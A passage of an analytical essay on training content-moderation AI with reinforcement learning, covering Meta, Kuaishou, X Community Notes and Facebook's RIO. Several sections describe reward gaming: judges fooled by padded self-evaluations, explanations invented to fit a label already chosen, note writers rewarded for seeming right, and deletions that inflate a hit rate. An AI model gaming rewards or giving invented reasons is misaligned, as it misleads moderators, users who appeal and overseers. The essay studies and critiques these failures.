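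The shorter reasoning also distorted the measured error rate. A second language model and a specialized tool checked the reasoning for false statements, and the error rate they found fell during training. But shorter reasoning contains fewer statements that could be false. If one statement in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 statements has two errors on average and an answer with three has 0.3, although the model is no more reliable.

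The remaining reasoning was also unreliable. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions and wandered off topic. Models that began with supervised training kept to the format but made more claims that had no basis in the content rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models produced a label first and then generated a plausible explanation to fit it. Their evidence is indirect, because a poor explanation doesn't show that the label came first. A better test would be to edit a step in the reasoning and check whether the label changes.

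*SingGuard* (2026) raises the same concern about a detector that gives a quick verdict before it reasons. Once the model has written "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning may only justify that word. The paper proposes calculating the reward from the whole answer as usual but excluding the first word from the update, so that training neither strengthens nor weakens the quick verdict on hard cases.

It is unclear whether any of this is reward gaming. The reward was meant to measure correct verdicts, and the models gave more of them. The reward did not encourage explanation, and short answers take less computation to produce. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) adds a reward for answers that are both correct and concise. But *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) counts it as reward hacking when a model answers medical questions without the detailed reasoning its designers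 asked for.

Reasoning seems to affect a model's verdict. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for chatbots and compared it with a version that had no reasoning step. The reasoning version had a higher F1 on five of six tests. On a test that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones, it scored 0.82, against 0.47 without reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation test, reasoning made the result slightly worse.

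The shrinkage alone looks to me more like the result of an incomplete reward than like gaming. The invented explanations are more serious, because a moderator who checks a decision, or a user who appeals it, would mistake them for the real reasons. The obvious response to both problems is to reward good reasoning, but doing so makes gaming in the strict sense possible.

### Four rewards instead of one

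Liu and colleagues replaced the single reward with the average of four:

total = ¼ × (accuracy + format + length + rubric)

The accuracy reward still depends on whether the model's verdict matches the expert's label. The format reward checks that the reasoning and the verdict are in the right places, and the length reward favors answers within a target length range. For the rubric reward, a judge, usually another language model, scores the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it follows the instructions and applies the rules correctly. In a profile-matching task, for instance, the judge checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly.

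The table gives F1 on one task for two models, with the paper's intervals in parentheses.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals for the first and last rows overlap for both models, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement may still be real, and it is more plausible because both models moved in the same direction. Rewarding length did not improve the first model, which suggests that making an answer longer is not enough to improve it. Even with all four rewards, precision was 0.54 for both models, so nearly half of the posts they flagged broke no rule.

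These figures are also hard to reconcile with the disagreement experiment, where the same task and Qwen3 model gave an F1 of 0.87. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Training settings can greatly affect results. When Liu and colleagues increased the batch size, the number of samples used for each update, from 128 to 1,024, recall at 90% precision on this task rose from 0.18 to 0.81. The gain of 0.12 from a better reward is small in comparison, and it might be different with other settings.

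### A judge that can be fooled

Equal weights give the judge a lot of influence. Suppose each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1. An answer with the right verdict and format but no reasoning gets 0.5. An answer with the wrong verdict gets 0.75 if it has the right format, a suitable length and full marks from the judge for its reasoning. If a group contains both, GRPO makes the wrong one more probable. A good judge would presumably mark down reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict, but then the training depends on having a good judge. Once every answer has the right format and length, those two parts cancel out within the group, and the judge's score counts for as much as the expert's label.

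*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge's score given for bad reasons, such as an answer's length or assurances that it is correct. Training raises the total score and can do this by raising the bias. On this account, reward gaming is a rise in the average bias term during training.

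The model can also exploit gaps in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two kinds, both of which could plausibly occur in moderation. A rubric might omit a criterion, such as whether the reasoning considers an exception for satire, so the model loses no credit for ignoring the exception. Or it might state a criterion too loosely. If the reasoning must cite a content rule, but not necessarily one that covers the post, the model can earn the credit by citing any rule.

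The experimental evidence comes from other fields. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used GRPO to train models on medical and scientific questions, and graded the answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step made the rubric harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models padded their answers with long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and describes rubrics' resistance to gaming as underexplored.

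According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, models that score each reasoning step separately can be especially prone to reward gaming, because their scores are noisier than a score for the whole answer.

In Meta's study, the rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward had leveled off. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was still learning about the task, but the score could also have risen because the model was learning to produce answers the judge rated highly. F1 rose too, which is stronger evidence of learning because F1 is calculated from the experts' labels, not the judge's ratings. But F1 measures only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved or only became more convincing. An independent judge, or moderators who hadn't seen the rubric scores, could settle that by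 rating the explanations.

Yang, Liu and colleagues at Kuaishou take the same route as Meta in *BLM-Guard* (2026), using GRPO to train a detector for video advertisements. A critique model scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, giving a 1 when both the reasoning and the conclusion fit the content rules.

### Scores near zero and one

Besides a verdict, a platform usually needs a score for how likely a post is to violate the rules, so that it can choose a threshold or decide which posts go to a moderator. The probability that a language model assigns to the word "true" in its verdict can serve as this score. But the model has often already stated its conclusion in its reasoning before it reaches that word, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Many wrong verdicts then have the same score as right ones, and no threshold can separate them.

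*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared the same safety detector with and without written reasoning, at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. The detector caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. In a set of 1,000 comments of which 50 break the rules, it would catch 20 violations without reasoning and 7 with it, with about 10 false alarms either way. At its default threshold, the reasoning version would catch 38 violations but wrongly flag about 145 innocent comments.

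For one harmless text, the model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Apple's detectors had not gone through reinforcement learning for moderation, so reasoning alone can push scores toward the extremes. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked even worse at strict thresholds. Combining the scores from both versions recovered much of what each did well.

One of two remedies Liu and colleagues tried was to sample several answers and average their scores. If four answers give probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, which reflects uncertainty that no single answer shows. This raised recall at 90% precision by up to 5 percentage points, with no further benefit beyond four answers. However, a single answer sampled at the same randomness setting gained 3 points over the baseline, so averaging may have contributed only 2, and it multiplies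 the computation needed for every decision.

In the other remedy, the model reasons, gives a first decision, answers some factual questions, such as whether the post contains a URL, and then gives a final decision. This raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%, which might make a nearly useless detector worth considering for a platform, but the result comes from a single task and has no published confidence interval. The concern in *SingGuard* also applies here, since a model that has committed to a first decision may answer the later questions to match it.

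### Trials outside Meta

The closest independent study, *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and describes a detector called Hi-Guard. A small supervised model first filters out posts that look safe. A larger model, trained with GRPO, then reads the remaining posts together with the content rules and assigns each post a four-level label. For example, the label for a post about teenagers in a bar starts at "minor" and ends at "underage drinking".

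The reward is the average score over the four levels, plus a point for correct format. A correct level earns 1. If the model confuses the right category with a neighboring one, it loses 1 point at the top level, 2 at the next, then 4, then 8. Getting three levels right and choosing a neighboring category at the last therefore scores (1 + 1 + 1 − 8) ÷ 4 = −1.25. Under the same general formula, a path that starts in the wrong area scores no worse than −0.25. In a group that contains both mistakes, GRPO would favor the larger one. There is no sign that Hi-Guard exploited this. On familiar categories, the graded reward raised recall from 77.8% to 80.5% and lowered precision from 60.5% to 59.3%.

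Hi-Guard only partly supports the case for reinforcement learning. On 14 categories that were absent from training, a supervised model had 39% precision and 49% recall. A model trained with GRPO on verdicts alone, with no content rules in its prompt, had 35% precision and 53% recall, which is hardly an improvement. The full system reached 53% and 59%. Much of its advantage came from parts of the design other than reinforcement learning. On categories seen in training, Hi-Guard was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than the verdict-only model, and the supervised filter alone accounted for 10.5 of those points. The larger model was trained on 24,000 posts, so the study also provides little evidence about learning from a few hundred.

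Five professional moderators ranked explanations from three versions of the system for 170 posts. They rated Hi-Guard's explanation best 73% of the time and the verdict-only model's best 15% of the time. All 170 verdicts were correct, so the ranking doesn't cover wrong verdicts, where a persuasive explanation would do the most harm. Even the examples that Li and colleagues chose to display are weak. For the bar photograph, Hi-Guard's reasoning never mentions the girls' ages and ends with the conclusion that nothing else is harmful, yet the verdict is underage drinking. For a studio portrait of children, the model writes that it is unclear whether there is any risk, then reports a violation. Both verdicts match the label, so the model received its full reward.

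RSafe, the guard model for chatbots, better supports the claim about data. Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 public examples and rewarded only format and accuracy. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and keeps the penalty for moving away from the original model. In four of six tests, RSafe had a higher F1 than GuardReasoner, a guard model trained on 127,000 examples. RSafe's training examples mostly came from the same collections as the tests, which probably helped. On a collection it had not seen, its F1 of 0.77 was level with that of Meta's Llama Guard 3.

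When Zheng and colleagues put that new collection's list of harm categories into the prompt, RSafe's F1 rose to 0.82 without any retraining. At Xiaohongshu, adding the rules to the verdict-only model's prompt similarly raised its accuracy on unfamiliar categories from 63% to 74%. These gains may be the detectors' most useful feature for a platform whose rules keep changing, and they depend as much on the rules in the prompt as on the model's training.

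### Stored labels and live posts

Meta's study used real posts, but its rewards came from stored expert labels rather than a live feedback loop. The randomness in GRPO makes the model try different ways of judging posts that experts have already labeled. Unlike exploration in Meta's review queue, it doesn't help find unlabeled violations. To keep learning after deployment, such a model would need a steady supply of new expert labels, and the platform would again have to choose which posts to label.

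Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Meta had recently begun testing moderation tools built on language models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wants them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Neither report links those models to the training method that Liu and colleagues describe.

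Hi-Guard ran on live content for ten days, processing a 10% sample of Xiaohongshu's posts with 79% recall and an average precision of 51% on risky content. The share of posts that needed a moderator fell by 56%, to 0.24%. Li and colleagues also describe a loop in which moderators' feedback would adjust the rules and recalibrate the reward, but they report no measurements of it, so the trial doesn't show whether the trained detector could keep learning from its own decisions.

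## Can user reports and ratings serve as the reward?

Expert labels arrive slowly, but users report videos, click "dislike" and complain in the comments all day, and this feedback is free to the platform. A platform might therefore hope to train its detector directly on these reactions.

Kuaishou went far in that direction with KuaiMod, a video detector it described in April 2025. KuaiMod is a language model that also accepts images, and it evaluates about 600,000 videos a day. Its input for each video includes still frames, the title, text transcribed from the picture and the soundtrack, and the most popular comments.

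Lu and colleagues state the reward as a lower report rate, but Kuaishou's training never uses that number. If it did, the detector could get a perfect score by removing every video, because users can't report videos they don't see. Even a weaker form of this incentive would favor demoting any video that might annoy someone. The report rate also describes the whole service, so Kuaishou couldn't use it to tell which of a day's 600,000 decisions were wrong.

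### The daily update

Each day, Kuaishou collects videos from five queues and presumes a verdict for each queue.

| Queue | How a video gets in | Presumed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Passed a manual quality review, has no reports and a dislike rate below 0.1% | Acceptable |
| High engagement | Is among the day's most popular videos | Acceptable |
| High report | Is among the day's most reported videos, with more than 30 reports | Violating |
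| High dislike | Is among the day's most disliked videos, with a dislike rate above 50% | Violating |
| Negative comments | Has more than 2,000 plays, and over 80% of its comments are negative | Violating |

The current version of KuaiMod then judges every video. Kuaishou sets aside the videos where KuaiMod's verdict matches the presumption, and a moderator decides the rest. Suppose KuaiMod cleared a prank video that drew 40 reports. The moderator may find that the prank breaks a rule, so KuaiMod was wrong, or that viewers merely found it tasteless, so KuaiMod was right. Only a few hundred cases a day go into training, so a daily update takes little compute.

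Selecting cases by user reactions is a sensible use of moderators' time. It can also catch high-confidence errors, which OpenAI's uncertainty sampling misses, because a video can draw many reports even if KuaiMod classified it as harmless with high confidence.

The method still misses violations that viewers enjoy. A pirated film clip may draw no complaints, so if KuaiMod clears it, the decision doesn't conflict with user feedback and no moderator reviews the clip. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a video is acceptable because some viewers find reporting a burden. Participants in *Exploring the Danmaku Content Moderation on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2024), a study of comments that scroll across videos, did, and they grew less willing to report.

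Wrongful demotions are even less likely to come back for review. Suppose KuaiMod demotes an innocent video that has ten reports. The reports keep it out of the high-quality queue. In the three complaint queues, the presumed verdict matches KuaiMod's mistaken one, so there is no conflict to resolve. The video can reach a moderator only through the high-engagement queue, but it is unlikely to become one of the day's most popular videos once Kuaishou has stopped promoting it.

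### Pairs of right and wrong answers

A moderator's verdict is only a label, while KuaiMod has to write out its reasoning. A larger model therefore receives the video together with the correct label, explains why the label fits, and rewrites the explanation as a step-by-step review. Kuaishou pairs this new answer with KuaiMod's original wrong one and trains on the pair by direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, training reduces

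loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(right) ÷ P₀(right)) − log(P(wrong) ÷ P₀(wrong))]).

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability a frozen reference copy gives the same answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and engineers choose the constant β. The goal of training is to widen the gap between how much more probable the right answer has become and how much more probable the wrong one has become.

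With β = 1, the model and the copy assign the same probabilities at the start, so the gap is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the gap becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair then has less influence on further training. With β = 0.1, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63, so the model can move much further from the copy before the pair loses its influence.

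The formula contains only β and the probabilities of written answers, so a video with 31 reports counts as much as one with 3,000.

The larger model receives the verdict before it generates its reasoning, so KuaiMod learns from justifications written to fit a conclusion. Moderators corrected faulty logic in the original training set, but a logically sound justification can still omit the real reason for a verdict. Meta's models gradually began fitting justifications to conclusions during training, whereas Kuaishou's training data is written that way from the start.

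### Dislike and rule-breaking

When the moderator agrees with KuaiMod rather than the users, Kuaishou saves the case as training data. The larger model writes an answer that lists what might upset viewers and explains why none of it breaks the content rules. After training on enough of these examples, KuaiMod should learn to allow videos that are revolting but within the rules, such as a close-up of dental surgery.

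KuaiMod's review procedure also limits the influence of comments. The model describes the frames, analyzes the title and transcripts, and uses viewers' comments only if it is still uncertain which category to choose. But these uncertain cases are the ones in which dislike is hardest to tell apart from rule-breaking. Hostile comments on a video by a member of an unpopular minority could therefore count against the video, though Lu and colleagues don't test for this.

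Users' complaints can also influence the list of violations. While building the training set, moderators found videos that fit no existing category. The larger model proposed new categories, moderators reviewed them, and the list grew from 15 to more than 100. Lu and colleagues compare this to common law, in which judges build on earlier cases. It lets Kuaishou respond quickly to new trends, but it weakens the distinction between disliked and forbidden videos. A type of video that enough people complain about can become a new violation, and the moderators' review is the only safeguard against this.

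A user's dislike of a video is a good reason to recommend fewer like it to that user, but not to hide such videos from everyone else. On its main site, Kuaishou feeds KuaiMod's judgments into its recommendation system, so that people with different tastes can see different borderline videos, while illegal or severely harmful ones stay hidden from everyone. Total viewing time rose by 0.063%.

### The benchmark

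Lu and colleagues tested KuaiMod on 1,000 videos, 578 acceptable and 422 violating. It classified 92.4% correctly, compared with 82.3% for the best competitor, an open model the team trained on the same data, and 76.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On violating videos, KuaiMod's precision was 97.0% and its recall 84.6%, which works out to 357 violations caught, 65 missed and 11 acceptable videos wrongly flagged.

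Without DPO, KuaiMod caught 341 violations and wrongly flagged 45 acceptable videos. Using DPO to train it on its own mistakes removed about three-quarters of those false alarms, but the mistakes came from stored training data. Lu and colleagues publish no comparison of KuaiMod with and without daily updates, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the updates help.

The test was also easy. Thirty annotators labeled the videos, and the benchmark kept only those with consistent labels, which excludes the borderline cases where moderators most need help. The acceptable videos came from the high-quality queue, so they had no reports and almost no dislikes, while the violating ones came from the three complaint queues. Every published variant of KuaiMod includes the comments in its input, and these reflect part of this difference. Many angry comments suggest that a video came from a complaint queue,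 whatever the video contains.

The mix of videos also inflates the precision figure. Violations made up 42% of the benchmark and are presumably far rarer among ordinary uploads. Suppose 2% of 100,000 uploads break the rules. With the same error rates, KuaiMod would catch 1,692 of the 2,000 violations and wrongly flag about 1,865 acceptable videos, for a precision of 48%.

### Fewer reports in the live tests

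Kuaishou then ran A/B tests on two of its services, comparing users who got the change with users who didn't. Reports fell by 24.34% on NEBULA and 18.98% on Featured, while daily users and total viewing time barely changed. Kuaishou ran KuaiMod only on videos with more than five reports, and stopped promoting those it classified as violating.

Demoting much-reported videos lowers reports almost automatically. If a service received 1,000 reports a day, 600 of them about videos that already had more than five reports, demoting half of those videos at random would cut reports by roughly 300, or 30%. In this hypothetical case, random demotion would reduce reports more than KuaiMod did. The real share of reports about such videos is unknown, so we can't tell from the published reductions how much was due to good judgment and how much to demoting much-reported videos. A better comparison group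 would have had the same number of equally reported videos demoted at random. Kuaishou could also have had moderators label a random sample of views to check whether violations fell.

The tests did not measure wrongful demotion. Lu and colleagues give no data on appeals, restorations or moderators' checks of the demoted videos. The benchmark's low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that wrongful demotions were rare, because its acceptable videos had no user reports and would never have qualified for the live test. Six reports were enough to send a video to KuaiMod, so a small group could trigger a review by filing false ones. Steady viewing time is little evidence either, because viewers who miss a wrongly demoted video watch the next one, even though its creator loses the audience.

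### Ratings from people who usually disagree

A user report shows that one person objected to a post, but not whether people with different views would object too. X, formerly Twitter, collects more informative judgments through Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if raters who have tended to disagree with each other in the past approve of it, and the post stays up either way.

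The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(user) is how generous one rater is. The product of the two f terms accounts for the effect of viewpoint on a rating, since f(user) reflects a rater's past pattern of agreement and in practice tracks political leaning. X uses i(note), the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, as the helpfulness score.

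For example, ignoring μ and i(user), suppose 80 raters have f = −1 and 20 have f = +1. Everyone in the larger group rates note A at 1, and everyone in the smaller group rates it at 0. Note B averages 0.75 in the larger group and 0.70 in the smaller. A has the higher simple average, 0.80 to 0.74. But the formula attributes most of A's support to viewpoint and scores it 0.5, compared with 0.725 for B, so a faction can't get a note through by numbers alone.

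*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), by researchers at X and four universities, proposes training AI note writers on this score, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A separate model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft and combine the predictions into an expected i(note), which would serve as the reward. Unlike Kuaishou's reports, the ratings would determine the size of the reward, but during training they would come from simulated raters. People would still rate every finished note.

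Li and colleagues warn that their proposal could lead to "helpfulness hacking". Raters judge whether a note seems right, so the writer would be rewarded for seeming right. If a blunt, accurate draft has a predicted score of 0.30 and a smoother one with an unsupported claim has 0.45, training favors the smoother one. Requiring approval from both sides removes partisan favoritism, but it doesn't prevent errors that both sides find plausible. A capable model could also assemble convincing sources for a false claim, making the error harder to spot. To help raters, Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack the note and another defend it. They also expect a writer trained only on the score to produce bland, inoffensive prose, so they propose rewarding novelty as well.

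### What X built

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Through March 2026, AI writers wrote 7.4% of all notes, and 18.0% of their notes earned helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). By June 2026, X's own Community Writer was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, its developers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

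One of the two language models in that system is CN Grok, which X trained on data about notes that people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't specify whether this training used reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether CN Grok implements the 2025 proposal.

The system also uses ratings to choose, filter and delete notes. It generates up to three drafts from each language model and keeps the one that scores highest on a small model trained on past ratings. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to earn helpful status. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a weak note after only three ratings. Picking the draft with the highest predicted approval favors persuasive notes for the same reason that training on approval would, though the effect is probably smaller with so few drafts.

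X also limits each AI writer's output according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided).

A hit rate of 10% allows a writer 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Suppose 100 notes end up as 25 helpful, 15 not helpful and 60 undecided. X subtracts the 15 from the 25 and divides by 100, which gives a hit rate of 10%. If the writer deletes the 15 failures before raters reach a verdict, X still counts them in the total but no longer subtracts them, so the hit rate rises to 25%. Deleting notes saves raters' time, which is why Miller and colleagues do it. Under the published formula, it can also raise a writer's limit from 50 notes a day to 500 without improving any of the notes.

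Nobody has shown that these incentives made the notes less accurate, partly because Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and use of raters' time but not accuracy. The closest evidence is a field test of a different AI writer, which was prompted but not trained on ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, published 1,614 of its notes on X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

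Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised the AI notes more often for good sources and unbiased language, which were the AI notes' clearest advantages. Among ratings below fully helpful, raters ticked "incorrect" in 24.0% of those for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups may still have differed in accuracy, because the AI notes drew fewer critical ratings to begin with and raters' ticks are not fact-checks. Approval therefore needs a separate check on accuracy. The most common extra complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, often because they corrected a joke or an opinion.

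A writer can raise its score with accurate notes by avoiding the disputes where a correction might matter most. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running an AI writer that specialized in election rumors. Volunteers and bots proposed over a hundred notes on one false story about a politician, and only about 2% had reached helpful status when she checked. To increase its output, her bot also began writing about health, where notes on topics such as body odor did well and notes on vaccine safety did badly. She cites a study of 1.9 million notes in *Science Advances*, which found that the system struggles to display corrections on polarizing subjects and attributed this to the consensus algorithm.

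Li and colleagues also feared that volunteers would lose interest. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues think this is because people saw a good note and felt no need to write another, but volunteers giving up could produce the same result. The total number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived, so readers see more corrections, but fewer authors may be writing them. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's report that eight bots write half of X's notes.

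X has since tried using feedback to improve a note while people are still rating it. In one test, an AI drafts a note on request and contributors revise it through ratings and suggestions (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*, 2026). Contributors can use suggestions to point out what to fix, such as an outdated source, which they can't do with a rating alone.

### User juries

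A platform can also ask users to judge whether somebody broke the rules. Riot Games did this with the Tribunal for its online game *League of Legends*. When other players had reported someone hundreds of times, experienced players read the chat logs from up to five matches and voted to punish or pardon. The majority decided each case, which drew about 100 to 150 votes according to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015). *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) used the verdicts to train a model that predicts the Tribunal's decisions.

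Riot also gave jurors an accuracy score and a ranking. "Accuracy" presumably meant agreeing with the majority, since there was no other verdict to compare against. Scoring jurors this way encourages them to vote as they expect others to vote, which makes the labels more consistent but not more correct.

Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, has used a similar jury since 2017 for comments, including those that users overlay on videos. For *Shifting platform governance*, Shang (2025) joined this jury, called the Disciplinary Committee, and judged 242 cases over eight months. About 300 members vote on each case and the majority usually decides it, though members can appeal to the platform. Based on the voting interface, Bilibili appears to use the verdicts to refine its detector, but Shang gives no details of the training.

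With 300 votes, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points, so the verdict measures committee members' views well. More votes can't correct a mistaken view that most members share. If one user in ten belongs to a community that uses a phrase affectionately, a typical jury of 300 has about 30 members who know this and 270 who may take the phrase for an insult. Shang found that, on average, only 26% of the jurors on a case regularly watched the kind of video involved. Members can also read one another's votes and comments, so the number of independent opinions may be far lower than 300.

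These labels take a lot of work. Members must handle at least 50 cases a month to stay on the committee, so 300 members doing the minimum would produce 50 verdicts a month, while Kuaishou's update needs a few hundred cases a day. The verdicts also cover a narrow range of content. Shang's cases were mostly about entertainment and daily life, and none were about politically sensitive subjects. A detector trained on them would learn little about the disputes where a public jury might contribute most.

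Users may not want to be judged this way either. Participants in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) strongly preferred panels of experts to juries of users, and 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views. Scoring votes with X's formula would reduce that risk by requiring agreement between jurors who usually disagree. But while X can choose not to show a disputed note, a platform must either keep or remove a disputed comment, so it would still need someone to decide the cases on which jurors split.

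## What can a system learn from what happens after it acts?

Besides collecting opinions about a post through reports, ratings and jury votes, a platform can track whether an account keeps posting spam after the platform acts, whether its owner stops logging in, or whether people across the platform see less hate speech. These outcomes are closer to what the platform wants to change, but they are harder to learn from because each has many possible causes. The system has to work out how much of each outcome to attribute to its own action, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Silence is especially ambiguous. If an account goes quiet after a warning, its owner may have reformed, opened a new account, or learned to write in ways the detector misses.

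### Facebook's Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer

Facebook deployed the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO) at the end of the third quarter of 2020. It designed RIO to choose a hate-speech classifier's training data, features, architecture and parameters, using metrics from the live platform as the reward. The company wanted to judge the classifier by its effect on users as well as its predictions.

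An action in RIO is the design of a whole classifier, not a decision about one post. In Meta's review queue, each verdict applies to one post, but RIO's reward covers everything that happens while a classifier is in use. If engineers change the training data and the features together and views of hate speech fall by 2%, the reward doesn't show which change helped, or whether views fell because the news was calmer that week.

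Meta described four components of RIO when it announced the system in November 2020. A data sampler estimates how useful each training example would be and picks the best ones. A model optimizer lets engineers define which features and parameters to search. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes candidate designs, and a simulator of the enforcement and ranking systems estimates how each candidate would perform online. Meta described only the sampler as working and was still preparing to deploy the other three, so the controller, which most clearly uses reinforcement learning, was not yet running. Even in the finished system, part of the reward would be the simulator's forecast of live results.

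Facebook's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) adds that RIO focuses training on violations that earlier classifiers had missed. Neither announcement gives the reward formula, the period over which Facebook measures the outcome, or the penalty for removing innocent posts. Neither reports a test comparing classifiers trained with and without RIO.

The Jerusalem Post's *AI that knows hate* quotes Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, comparing RIO to a chess program that learns to score. Unlike a chess program, which receives the result of every game, a platform never gets a complete list of the hate speech it missed.

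Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, raised doubts within weeks in Interconnects' *Facebook Case Study*. He complained that Facebook hadn't explained what an A/B test of hate-speech enforcement would measure, and found it bizarre that its diagram listed advertisement clicks and user responses among the metrics. He also worried that reinforcement learning might just change the definition of hate speech. That could happen if user reactions determine the reward, because a classifier would then gain more from catching posts that annoy their viewers than from catching hateful posts whose viewers enjoy them. It would end up enforcing something other than the content rules, even though those rules hadn't changed. Moderators' labels would limit this effect, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the reward formula.

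### Why the fall in prevalence doesn't settle the matter

Hate speech's share of views on Facebook fell quickly after the launch. It made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020, 7 or 8 in the next quarter, and 5 by the second quarter of 2021. It then fell to 3, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021).

Meta had said its next enforcement report would help it assess RIO. In that report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021), Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, doesn't mention RIO and attributes the lower prevalence mainly to changes in News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see on Facebook. More than half of the fall in prevalence up to mid-2021 happened in that quarter, based on the midpoint of each published range.

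Two quarters later, Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) credits both better detection and the ranking changes, and names RIO as one example of progress in AI. Facebook had also deployed a new multilingual model and Linformer, which lets large language models run with less computation, around the same time as RIO. In prepared remarks on a press call, transcribed in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Q2 2021* (2021), Schroepfer said he expected RIO to keep lowering prevalence, but he gave no separate figure for its contribution.

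It may be impossible to divide the credit between better classifiers and changes to ranking. News Feed's ranking uses the estimated probability that a post breaks the rules, so a better classifier also improves the ranking. Suppose a better classifier alone would prevent one view of hate speech in 10,000, stronger demotion alone would also prevent one, and both together would prevent three. The third can't be credited to either change alone. Facebook could still have measured what RIO added to everything else by randomly assigning some users to classifiers trained without it.

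A change in measurement can also look like a change in the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports Q2 2024* (2024) describes a rise in measured prevalence that came from more accurate labeling, not from more violations. A system rewarded for lowering prevalence would have been penalized for the improved labeling.

Removal figures are even easier to misread. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, its detectors found over 97% before any user reported it. But a platform that removes only 30 of 1,000 hateful posts, and finds 29 of those 30 itself, also has a rate of 97%. Rosen's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* acknowledges that the rate doesn't show what the company misses. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents. According to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*, the *Journal* reported that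 Facebook removed only a low-single-digit percentage of posts that broke its rules. The drop in prevalence and the low removal rate could both be right, since demoting a post reduces its views without removing it.

### Choosing between responses

Meta's Predictive Response Optimization (PRO) makes credit assignment easier by measuring outcomes one account at a time. Its overall goal is to minimize total abuse while keeping each kind of side effect within a set limit. For example, it might allow as few spam posts as possible while blocking no more than 10,000 legitimate ones.

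Solving this for all accounts at once would take too long, so PRO gives each account its own reward, the weighted sum of abuse and costs described earlier. A separate controller adjusts the weights. It takes a sample of the previous day's accounts, tries sets of weights close to the current ones, and predicts the total abuse and costs for each set. It keeps the set with the least predicted abuse among those whose predicted costs stay within the budgets. Engineers therefore don't have to decide how many spam posts equal one blocked legitimate post, but someone still has to set the budgets.

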